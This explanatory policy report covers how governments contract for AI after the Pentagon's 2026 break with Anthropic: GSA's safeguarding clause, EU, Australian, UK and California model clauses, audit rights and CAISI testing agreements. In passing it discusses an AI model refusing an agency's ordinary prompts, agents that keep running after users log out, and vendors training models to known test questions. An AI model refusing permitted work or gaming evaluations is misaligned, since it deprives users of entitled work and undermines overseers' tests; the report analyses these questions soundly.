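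Without a matching contract term, nobody may know who is supposed to act. An agency can easily stop a language model that only answers questions by blocking its users. An agent, a model that carries out a task over hours with access to other software, may keep working after its user has logged out, so someone has to end the running process and cancel the passwords it was using. That may be the vendor if the agent runs in the vendor's cloud, or Palantir or a military administrator on a system like Maven. A useful clause would name the responsible party, set a time limit in minutes, and require a rehearsal before deployment. It could also require the operator to preserve the records needed to find out what went wrong, which an emergency shutdown might otherwise destroy.

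Dependence on one vendor limits all of this in practice. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, by early September. At the July hearing that Parloff followed, the government's lawyer gave September 30 as the completion date. Constantin reports that in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said about 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The Treasury removed Claude within a week of Trump's order.

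The Pentagon had a clear right to stop using Claude, and its political leaders were eager to do so, but it still needed more than six months. A commander who discovered in March that Claude was proposing bad targets could have switched it off that day, but would then have had to fight without the work it was doing. An untested replacement might have been worse. The right to shut Claude down would have been more useful if the Pentagon had kept a second model tested and connected, which costs money even in years when the backup isn't needed. Military buyers had already faced this problem with Starlink's satellite service and the F-35 fighter, whose suppliers they could not quickly replace.

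The government's dependence on a vendor also weakens the vendor's right to leave. Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same post, said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump warned in another post that if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. Neither post cited a contract term requiring the company to stay.

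## The standard clause for US civilian agencies

Civilian agencies now have a standard term that gives them time to test a new model before they lose access to the old one. It is part of clause 552.239-7001, which GSA circulated on March 6, 2026, revised on June 17, and made mandatory for new contracts on October 19. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA meant the clause for contracts that many agencies share, including the Federal Supply Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated commercial offers. An agency that contracts with an AI company outside these channels does not automatically get the clause.

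The March draft came out a week after the government's break with Anthropic, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents it as following that quarrel. The draft's heading has a February date, so GSA had probably started writing before the break. The draft contained a civilian version of the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth had ordered for the Pentagon in January.

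### The orders behind the clause

Most of the duties in the clause come from the White House. Many of the terms on safety and data come from two memoranda that its budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Before an agency lets a system influence decisions such as who receives a benefit, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and make sure a person can intervene. Agencies need information from vendors to do this, so GSA's March draft required vendors to supply the information needed for an impact assessment.

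M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. It directs them to specify in the contract who owns the data, to stop vendors from training models on nonpublic government data without consent, and to avoid depending on one supplier. It also includes a preference for American AI. In March, GSA turned that preference into a flat ban on foreign systems and components, and in June it replaced the ban with a risk-based test.

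The neutrality rules come from Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In it, President Trump set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that agencies buy. A model must be truthful about facts, and it must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and if they terminate a contract because the vendor failed to comply, they must charge the vendor the cost of decommissioning the model.

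OMB explained how to do this in M-26-04, issued in December 2025. In a May letter to its buyers, the Department of Energy (2026) applied the policy to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. The letter exempts AI that is part of a national security system but encourages buyers to follow the policy for such AI where practicable.

### What the March draft would have taken from vendors

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms because GSA treated it as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks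 first among the documents in its commercial contracts, well above any software license.

Together, these three terms would have removed most of the limits a vendor can set. The draft did not define "discretionary", but few laws require an AI company to block questions about nerve agents or malware, so almost any safety filter would have counted as discretionary. The draft was also in some tension with M-26-04, in which OMB had just told agencies to collect vendors' acceptable-use policies as basic documentation. Under GSA's draft, those policies would have had little force against the agencies that collected them.

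One sentence narrowed the ban on refusals by exempting vendors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights. Vendors could therefore keep refusals that came from training, but would have had to remove those that came from a filter or from an instruction they add to every conversation. This distinction makes sense as engineering, since a vendor can switch off a filter in minutes while retraining may take months. It makes less sense for safety, because the filter may be the more reliable protection.

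The best argument for the ban is that Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, and the ban would have given the agency a contractual right to insist on answers. But a filter also guards against people the agency would never approve, such as an intruder with a stolen password. Although the license covered only lawful purposes, a filter can't determine whether someone asking about a pathogen is doing assigned work. A vendor would have had to either risk breaching the contract each time its filter blocked a real scientist or remove the filter, which would also have helped intruders.

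The draft did allow an agency and a vendor to agree to revise the license paragraph for a single order, so the CDC could have accepted a filter on weapons questions with an exception for named laboratories. But the vendor would have had to persuade each agency separately.

### The three versions compared

GSA first planned to put the clause into its Schedule contracts that spring. After industry protested, it extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed the clause (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The June version was a substantial rewrite, and GSA changed it again before October.

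| Part of the clause | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Text effective October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License to use the system | For any lawful government purpose | Narrowed | No sign that GSA restored the March wording |
| Refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Banned | Unclear; the ban was part of the license that GSA narrowed | Unclear; probably gone |
| Precedence over the vendor's terms | Yes | Apparently kept | Kept, and spelled out for terms of service and click-through agreements |
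| Government's own tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Apparently kept | Kept; the vendor owes "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Notice within 72 hours | Security incidents | Kept | Material violations of the clause; unclear for security incidents |
| Notice within seven days of weakened guardrails | Yes | Apparently kept | Kept, for material changes |
| Right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
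| Neutrality rules | Both principles, with liability for decommissioning costs | Stricter, but with capped liability and a chance to cure | Mostly removed; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy |

"Apparently kept" means the term appears in both the March and October versions. GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of its rewritten rules. The memorandum that authorizes them, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), encourages readers to compare the old and new language with AI tools.

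The narrower license is the most important change for vendors, and PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a FedScoop reporter's detailed account of the October text, mentions neither the broad license nor the ban on refusals, which is some evidence that both were removed.

If they are, the precedence rule has less effect than it seems to, because it overrides only those vendor terms that conflict with the clause. The clause no longer promises every lawful use, so a usage policy that bans tracking people without their consent would not conflict with it and would apply as part of the vendor's ordinary license. The March version would have overridden that policy. Both versions would override a term that lets the vendor's staff read customers' conversations to improve the product, because it conflicts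 with the rules on government data.

### Tests, notices and suspension

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as the vendor deploys and configures it for government users. This is better than testing a demonstration copy, which may have different filters and instructions. Under the March draft, the government also owned its benchmarks and could keep them secret. That rule was sensible because a vendor that knows the test questions can train a model to answer them.

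The right to test is of little use to an agency that has no tests to run. A small agency that buys a chatbot for form letters will not write a benchmark for whether the chatbot deceives people. GSA could do this once for all agencies on USAi, its testing platform, but the clause does not require any agency to test anything.

Before replacing a model, a vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version change, or 15 days for a minor one. The technology writer Zava (2026) recommends in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that private companies copy this term, but cautions that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. A month of side-by-side testing would have eased some of the Pentagon's worry about hidden guardrails, but the vendor may retire the old model even if the new one fails the agency's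 tests.

The protection is weaker when a contractor resells another company's model. The contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's retirement notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which announced on September 30 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A reseller that took all five days would have left an agency just under eight weeks to find out whether the replacement worked.

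A vendor must also notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less accurate. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm the vendor found. As Zava points out, the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change. If an update in June makes a model more willing to explain how to defeat a building's alarm system, and the vendor notices in August, the agency may not hear about it until a week later, after using the weaker model since June. A vendor that never looks for such changes would never have to report one. The term also doesn't clearly cover new refusals, which the Pentagon feared, unless they make the model perform worse.

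The 72-hour notice in the March draft applied to computer security incidents. It used the statutory definition of an incident, which mainly covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and violations of security policy. The contractor had to report confirmed or suspected incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, send daily updates until it had resolved them, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. PubK, a publisher on government contracting, lists the 72-hour notice among the June requirements. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes a duty in the October version to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause itself. This duty is useful because an agency can hardly find out on its own that a vendor has trained a model on its data.

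Neither kind of notice fits the accidents that people usually mean by AI safety. For example, a veterans' agency's chatbot might advise some patients to stop taking their medication even though nobody has broken into the system and the model has not changed since the agency bought it. A vendor that learned of the problem from another customer might have no clear duty under either deadline to tell the agency. A short additional term requiring notice of any serious harm or newly discovered dangerous behavior would create that duty.

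GSA also broadened the right to suspend use. In March and June the government could suspend a system until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues". Now it may do so "at any time". This is better for safety because an agency that sees alarming behavior can stop first and investigate afterwards. An agency could always have told its staff to log out, but the vendor might have argued that this broke the contract.

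For systems that work in several steps, the vendor must supply a summary of what the system did, including which model handled the request, which sources it retrieved and which people had access. Zava quotes the clause's warning that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The March draft required a rationale for each routing decision and direct links to every source. The October version covers only steps the system performs and records, and the vendor may develop capabilities that do not yet exist on a best-effort basis. An investigator could use such a record to find out which file an agent opened before it made a mistake, but probably could not learn why the agent acted as it did.

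### Data protection and what vendors can see

The clause's change of title suggests that its focus shifted toward protecting data. GSA called the March draft "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" and the later versions "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The government owns what its employees type and what the model produces for them. The vendor may not train other models on this material. At the end of the contract, the vendor must delete everything, including any models it fine-tuned for the agency, and document the deletion.

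In October GSA added protection for "government usage context", meaning information that exists only because an agency used the model and that reveals something about the agency's nonpublic work. Tillipman had proposed a similar test at a GSA listening session in July. Suppose a tax agency's staff suddenly ask a model thousands of questions about how dental practices keep their books. No single question is secret, but a vendor that saw the pattern could guess that the agency planned to audit dentists. The definition covers conclusions drawn from combining many records, so the vendor would have to protect the pattern as well as the prompts.

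These rules protect the public's records but also make it harder for a vendor to notice misuse. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, under which a vendor's employees could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each access. According to Will, the October text lets companies that provide hosting, support, security and similar services handle the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Checking whether the customer has broken the vendor's usage policy is not obviously part of performing the contract. A vendor could therefore keep its ban on tracking people without their consent but have no way of learning that an agency had ignored it.

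GSA was probably right to put confidentiality first. People who send the government their tax returns and medical histories have not agreed to let an AI company's staff read them. But if the vendor can't watch for misuse, someone else outside the office using the model should. Under the clause, the agency receives the audit trail, and an inspector general could ask for it if someone gave the inspector a reason to look.

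### What remains of the neutrality rules

The March version of the clause required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles and not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers. In June, GSA relaxed much of the clause but made these rules stricter, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Crowell & Moring noted that GSA also softened the penalty by capping the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs and requiring written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause.

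Technology companies and advocacy groups, which agree on little else, both raised concerns about the principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Four advocacy groups, including EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), named the principles as one of their key concerns in a joint letter.

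GSA then removed most of the language. Vendors must now make reasonable efforts to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first when users ask for facts, and that acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The cap on decommissioning costs is 25 percent of the affected order, so a vendor that lost a $2 million order for cause would owe at most $500,000. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Tillipman's reaction to the changes, which she said showed how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually".

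The clause still requires vendors to hand over documentation and testing methods related to the principles on request, and it still allows the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but told Will that she did not know what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the shorter text left less opportunity for political abuse, though an official could still "attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

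The duty to be accurate and admit uncertainty makes a model safer to rely on, but the test for ideological content does not. That test is more worrying when combined with the broader right to suspend. An official who dislikes a model's answers about vaccines or climate change no longer needs to identify a performance problem before suspending it. The vendor would have no finding to contest and a strong incentive to change the answers.

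The executive order is also still in force, and it requires contracts to include both principles, while GSA's clause now covers mainly truthfulness. A cautious agency lawyer may conclude that an individual purchase needs an added neutrality term. Vendors would then face the deleted language again in contracts with individual agencies.

### Who has to comply

The June draft drew six formal comments in its first three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), but more than 75 by the end of the summer. Many were about how far down the supply chain the duties should go. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) wrote that the June requirements would reach developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including companies that were not party to the government's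 contract.

PSC called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that publishes a model for free may never learn that a government contractor is using it, so the contractor has nobody to sign the terms. Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely agreed, and the October duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. The prime contractor must use best efforts to vet those subcontractors.

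Andrews's principle is right for the data rules, since a company that never receives an agency's prompts can't leak them. It works badly for the safety terms, because the company that trained a model knows most about its flaws. If the clause doesn't cover that company, the duty to report weakened guardrails falls on a prime contractor that may not know they have weakened. GSA could have treated the safety terms separately from the data rules, for example by requiring the contractor to test any model whose developer has made no promises.

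GSA also narrowed the clause to AI that the government is buying. The clause normally doesn't cover a consulting firm's internal use of a chatbot while working for an agency, but it does cover word processors and similar tools with a built-in language model if the model is a material feature. Contractors need not pass down the rules on foreign control for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. This exception doesn't apply to models with only public weights, which include most well-known open models.

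Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the clause, and PSC had asked for a phased timeline. Instead, buyers had to start using the clause three weeks after GSA posted it. *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a comment from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had supported the goal of secure procurement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, told Will that the final text contained many improvements but that parts of it could still keep companies out of the government market.

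### A rule that GSA can change by memorandum

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which departs from the published regulations for a whole category of contracts. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, signed the memorandum that authorizes it, RGO-2026-01. GSA first issued the memorandum in January as part of a general rewrite of its purchasing rules and added the AI clause on September 28. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it in new solicitations from October 19.

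They may also add it to existing contracts, but GSA's rules call for "appropriate consideration", which means a party taking on new burdens should get something in return. GSA planned to include the clause in an update of its Schedule contracts on November 6.

According to Koses, a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the regulations. Making it part of the regulations requires a formal rulemaking, in which GSA publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, takes comments and issues a final rule. The two rounds of comments GSA has already held do not replace this process. GSA wrote in the notice that accompanied the June draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it was gathering views before deciding on a deviation, a rulemaking or both. It has not announced dates for a rulemaking.

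Until GSA finishes that process, it can rewrite the clause with another memorandum. It could add a duty to report dangerous behavior, or bring back the license for any lawful purpose. A vendor that has already signed would normally keep its terms until it agreed to new ones, but one bidding for its first contract would have to accept the latest version or negotiate an exception.

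## Audit rights and other governments' model clauses

An audit right is a contractual right to inspect or test a system, or to obtain records about it or its use. GSA's clause includes one kind, the right to test a model. The European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI that contain a more detailed audit right. Australia, the UK and California have taken other approaches. The American and British governments also test some AI models under separate agreements with the developers, whether or not they buy those models.

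### What an audit right has to settle

An auditor may get anything from a folder of the vendor's own reports to a copy of the model.

| What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as test reports and risk assessments | Whether the vendor looked for the obvious dangers | Anything the vendor did not test or write down |
| Logs | What the system did in real cases, and who used it | Why it did so |
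| Test access | How the system handles the auditor's own questions | Rare failures, and abilities that a refusal hides |
| Training data | Gaps and biases, or data the vendor had promised not to use | How the finished model behaves |
| Model weights | How easily someone could retrain the model to stop refusing | Much of what the numbers mean, since methods for reading them are immature |

Testers who can use only the ordinary product can't measure abilities that its safeguards block. If a tester asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have answered correctly. Someone who got around the safeguard might get that answer. Testers therefore need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, which a vendor will give only to people it trusts.

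The drafter also has to decide who inspects, when, and who pays. An agency's own staff know how they use the system but may not know how to test it. An outside firm may have the skill, but it has a reason to be lenient if the vendor chooses and pays it. The contract should also give the vendor a deadline for fixing what the auditor finds. Otherwise, an agency whose audit finds serious problems may have no remedy except ending the contract.

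Almost all of these rights let the buyer inspect the vendor. Checking compliance with limits on use requires the vendor to inspect the agency, because the agency is the party that might break them. Sellers of business software often reserve the right to audit their customers, for example to check whether a company that paid for 500 users has 700. Checking for mass surveillance would reveal more about the customer's work than counting users does, because it means reading prompts, which a government has good reasons to keep private. Vendors that can see prompts usually can because they run the servers, not because they negotiated an audit right.

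The agency could let a neutral outside auditor with a security clearance read a sample of its logs and tell the vendor only whether the use had broken the agreed limits. None of the government model clauses discussed here provides for this.

### The European Union's clauses

The EU's Community of Practice on Procurement of AI, a network for public buyers, first published model clauses in September 2023, drawing on terms that Amsterdam had written for its own purchases of algorithms. According to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the 2025 revision aligned them with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The clauses have a full version for systems the Act calls "high-risk", such as those used to decide who receives public benefits, and a light version for the rest.

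Suppose a city uses the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to buy a system that ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent.

**Risk management.** Before delivery, the vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse, such as a caseworker treating a high score as proof of fraud. The vendor must then test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and repeat the tests in the city's computing environment if the city asks. It must keep the risk assessment up to date throughout the contract.

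The weak point is that the vendor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The city can narrow that judgment by filling in a blank annex on required accuracy, for instance by stating that the system may flag no more than 2% of honest claimants. A city that leaves the annex vague will have trouble proving that the system failed.

**Records.** The system must log events automatically, in enough detail to identify situations that endanger people's safety or rights. The vendor keeps the logs until the contract ends, then hands them over. Real-time access to the logs is optional, but a city that expects complaints from claimants should probably insist on it.

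The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The vendor has to build this control for the buyer before delivery.

An optional clause requires the vendor to help the city explain to a claimant what part the system played in a decision. A further option extends this duty to the source code, the training data and the reasons for choosing a particular model, but does not mention the model's weights.

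The city may audit the vendor once per calendar year, and again after any "Substantial Modification" of the system. It can conduct the audit itself or hire an independent auditor. The vendor must provide the information the city requires, make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. The city pays the auditor and normally pays the vendor a reasonable fee for cooperating, but owes the vendor no fee if the audit uncovers a breach. The vendor cannot suspend its duties because of a dispute over that fee.

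The city then writes a report, which sets a reasonable deadline for fixing any defects. A vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The clauses do not specify a penalty, so the city's remedies depend on the rest of the contract and on national law. The city may publish the audit's conclusions, which could worry a vendor with other public customers more than the default does.

The duty to fix defects applies when the vendor has failed to comply with obligations "under this article", meaning the article on audits. Read literally, the clause sets no repair deadline for a vendor that cooperated fully with an audit, even if the audit exposed a biased system. The drafters surely did not intend this, and a separate clause requires immediate correction when the vendor has reason to think the system does not conform. But a city's lawyers should change the wording before signing.

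The clauses give the vendor almost no way to see how the city uses the system. The vendor may ask for information it reasonably needs to manage risks, but the city can withhold anything confidential. If caseworkers began using the fraud scores to decide whose children to take into care, the vendor would have no right to inspect the caseworkers' records.

The light form covers many of the same subjects, including transparency, risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. A city might use the light form for a chatbot that answers questions about library opening hours.

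No public body has to use either form. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding templates, and the Commission calls them working documents that do not reflect its official position. They bind a vendor only after a buyer includes them in a signed contract. There seems to be no public count of contracts that include them, so it is hard to know whether they have changed how anyone buys AI.

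The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells is skeptical of the EU's model clauses for AI procurement. His *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* argues that the 2025 revision was minor and that its commentary does little to explain how buyers should fit the clauses into the rest of a contract. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, about the first version, he called the technique a "conveyor belt" that would carry the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts. The provision that lets the vendor judge its own remaining risk supports his criticism. Still, a city can enforce the audit article itself, without waiting for a regulator to act.

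### Australia, the UK and California

Australia's model clauses are organized by how AI enters a purchase rather than by how risky it is. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the federal government, published version 2.0 on March 17, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses* explains that one set of terms is for services in which the seller may use AI to do the work, and another is for sellers who help an agency develop its own AI tools. The first set is meant for cases such as a consulting firm using a chatbot to draft a report on hospital funding, whereas the EU forms are written for the purchase of an AI system, and GSA's clause normally leaves out a contractor's internal use.

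Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) note in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* that the clauses are not mandatory, though they expect private customers to copy at least some of them. AGS's *Legal update no. 327*, from the Australian government's lawyers, adds that agencies can adapt the clauses for software or cloud services with built-in AI. The Digital Transformation Agency also offers a contract template, as guidance only, and plans to add terms for AI that runs on an agency's own machines, which are the terms a defense or intelligence customer would be most likely to need. Nobody seems to have published figures on the use of the Australian clauses or the EU ones.

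The UK has relied more on advice about how to buy AI. Its 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* tell buyers to assess their data before they start and to avoid opaque algorithms and dependence on one vendor. A procurement policy note first issued in 2024 gives departments sample questions for finding out whether bidders will use AI. Good questions before signing can prevent a bad purchase, but a department that wants to inspect the system later still needs a contract term giving it the right to do so.

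California already has a mandatory rule, but it covers disclosure, not safety. Bidders must tell the state in writing if they will supply generative AI or use it to do the work, according to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). The state has moved its contract language on generative AI into its general terms. State officials told vendors that an earlier disclosure form would not disqualify anyone, Industry Insider — California reported.

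Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going further in the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), issued on March 30. He told two departments to recommend new certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards on subjects including harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and civil rights violations such as unlawful surveillance. This is the closest any of these governments has come to making safety attestations a condition of sale. But the order says only that the certifications "may be incorporated" into state contracting, and Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest". The recommendations were due by July 28, and the state does not appear to have published them.

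An attestation costs much less than an audit because the vendor does the work, but it is much weaker evidence. A company can truthfully attest that it has a policy against biased models and still sell one. If the attestation is false, the vendor may face legal claims, as contractors have over false statements about cybersecurity, but only if someone discovers that it is false. California could solve this by adding a right to inspect the evidence behind each attestation.

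Newsom has since turned to laws that apply to AI developers whether or not they sell to the state. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes two that he signed in September. One sets up a system for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. A week later, he asked for advice in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on requiring large developers to have such organizations on site for periodic audits.

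These laws could help public buyers too. A county that cannot test a model itself could require the vendor to produce a report from a certified organization. The county will have to wait for the state to publish the certification criteria, which are due by May 1, 2027.

### Government testing agreements

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, tests new models under agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

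The access is deeper than most purchasing contracts provide. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the government may evaluate models before and after public release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which testers need to measure a model's full capabilities.

Nothing public indicates that CAISI could block a release because of a bad test result. NIST, the center's parent institute, describes the May agreements as "industry collaborations" in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The White House finished a wider testing framework in August, but it is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails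 are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote that the new process could influence how companies develop AI even while many of its details stay confidential.

The government can act on a finding if it has some other power. In June, for example, it used export controls, not a testing agreement, to get two Anthropic models switched off. A developer might still delay a release to stay on good terms with the administration, but that depends more on politics than on the agreement.

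Publishing test results would give the center some influence of its own, since customers could avoid a model that had done badly. But CAISSI has stopped publishing them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Congress began asking why in August. The center has no permanent leader, and former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report there informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an earlier report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the findings. Others think working closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

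CAISSI could use more funding. It gets $10 million a year and has agreements with at least five developers, so it has at most $2 million per developer even if it does nothing else. The Associated Press puts the budget of its British counterpart at about eight times as much.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. It has tested models before release since 2024, some of them jointly with its American counterpart, but the government set it up as a research body, not a regulator. The British government's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are explicitly not legally binding. The institute may be better equipped than the American center, but it too has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

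The White House has asked the companies to find their own auditors. In September, six companies signed a pledge that *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) summarizes as a plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have now agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a board committee review by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines also do not require the companies to show the results to government customers, so an agency that wants to read its vendor's audit will have to ask for that in its contract.

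### Where audits fail

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. An auditor who inspects classified work needs a security clearance, which in the United States a government agency must sponsor. The Pentagon would probably have to sponsor even a neutral auditor checking how it uses a model. An inspector general already has clearance and some independence, but works for the government and has no duty to report to the vendor.

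A vendor may reasonably fear that an outside auditor who sees its training methods will later work for a competitor. The EU clauses leave this problem mostly to the main contract. A buyer can reduce the risk by having the auditor work on the vendor's premises, take no copies and report only conclusions, but other experts then cannot check the auditor's work.

Many vendors do not have the information an auditor needs. If the city's fraud system runs on another company's language model, the vendor can open its own offices and files but has probably never seen the model's training data. According to a drafting note in the EU clauses, the article on data assumes that the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to that data. The model's developer may have no contract with the city. In that case, unless the vendor has negotiated its own inspection rights, the auditor cannot inspect the model,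 which is the most important part of the system.

If the city audits in January and the vendor switches to a new model in February, the EU clauses allow a second audit that year only when the switch is a "Substantial Modification". The definition excludes changes that the vendor foresaw or planned in its original assessment. A vendor that wrote "we will adopt the newest model every quarter" into that assessment could argue that none of its updates qualifies. The city could demand documents at any time but might have to wait until the next January to send in an auditor.

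A better term would tie the audit to a named version of the model and require the vendor to rerun an agreed set of tests before any new version goes live. The city would keep some of the test questions secret and change them from time to time. GSA's side-by-side testing period provides only part of this.

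## What a government can do to a vendor that refuses

A city whose vendor refuses an audit clause will normally look for another vendor. When Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term, the Pentagon had harsher options, and within ten days in February and March 2026 it threatened or used most of them. President Trump added a ban across the federal government. Anthropic went to two courts, one of which struck down most of these measures in August. In September, the other upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

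### Six steps, from mild to harsh

| Step | Main legal test | What happened to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Not buying | Hardly any, unless the reason is the vendor's protected speech | Always open to the Pentagon |
| Terminating a contract | The government's own convenience | Federal contracts still in place in summer 2026, under a court injunction |
| Excluding the product from defense systems | A written finding of supply chain risk, with no milder measure reasonably available | Two designations, both dated March 3 |
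| Barring contractors from using it | The same finding, and only for certain government work | Hegseth tried to ban all commercial dealings |
| Banning it across the government | Normally debarment, with notice, a chance to respond and proof of a cause | Trump ordered a ban on social media |
| Compelling the vendor to sell | A presidential judgment that the order serves national defense | Hegseth threatened it on February 24 |

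The government can choose its suppliers almost as freely as a private buyer can, as the Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). The main constitutional limit is that a government generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on public matters. The Court set that limit in a 1996 case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized his county's commissioners.

Termination for convenience is almost as easy. A vendor that contests one usually has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion.

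Officials normally use debarment to shut a company out of all federal contracts. They must prove a cause such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, and the exclusion usually lasts no more than three years. Under the FAR, they may debar a company to protect the government but not as punishment. Declining a proposed contract term is not a listed cause, though the list ends with a catch-all for other serious conduct.

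The government can also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to force a company to sell. As the act stood in February 2026, the president could require a company to accept contracts he considered necessary for national defense and to perform them ahead of its other orders. Trump invoked it in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine, and its managers could face up to a year in prison.

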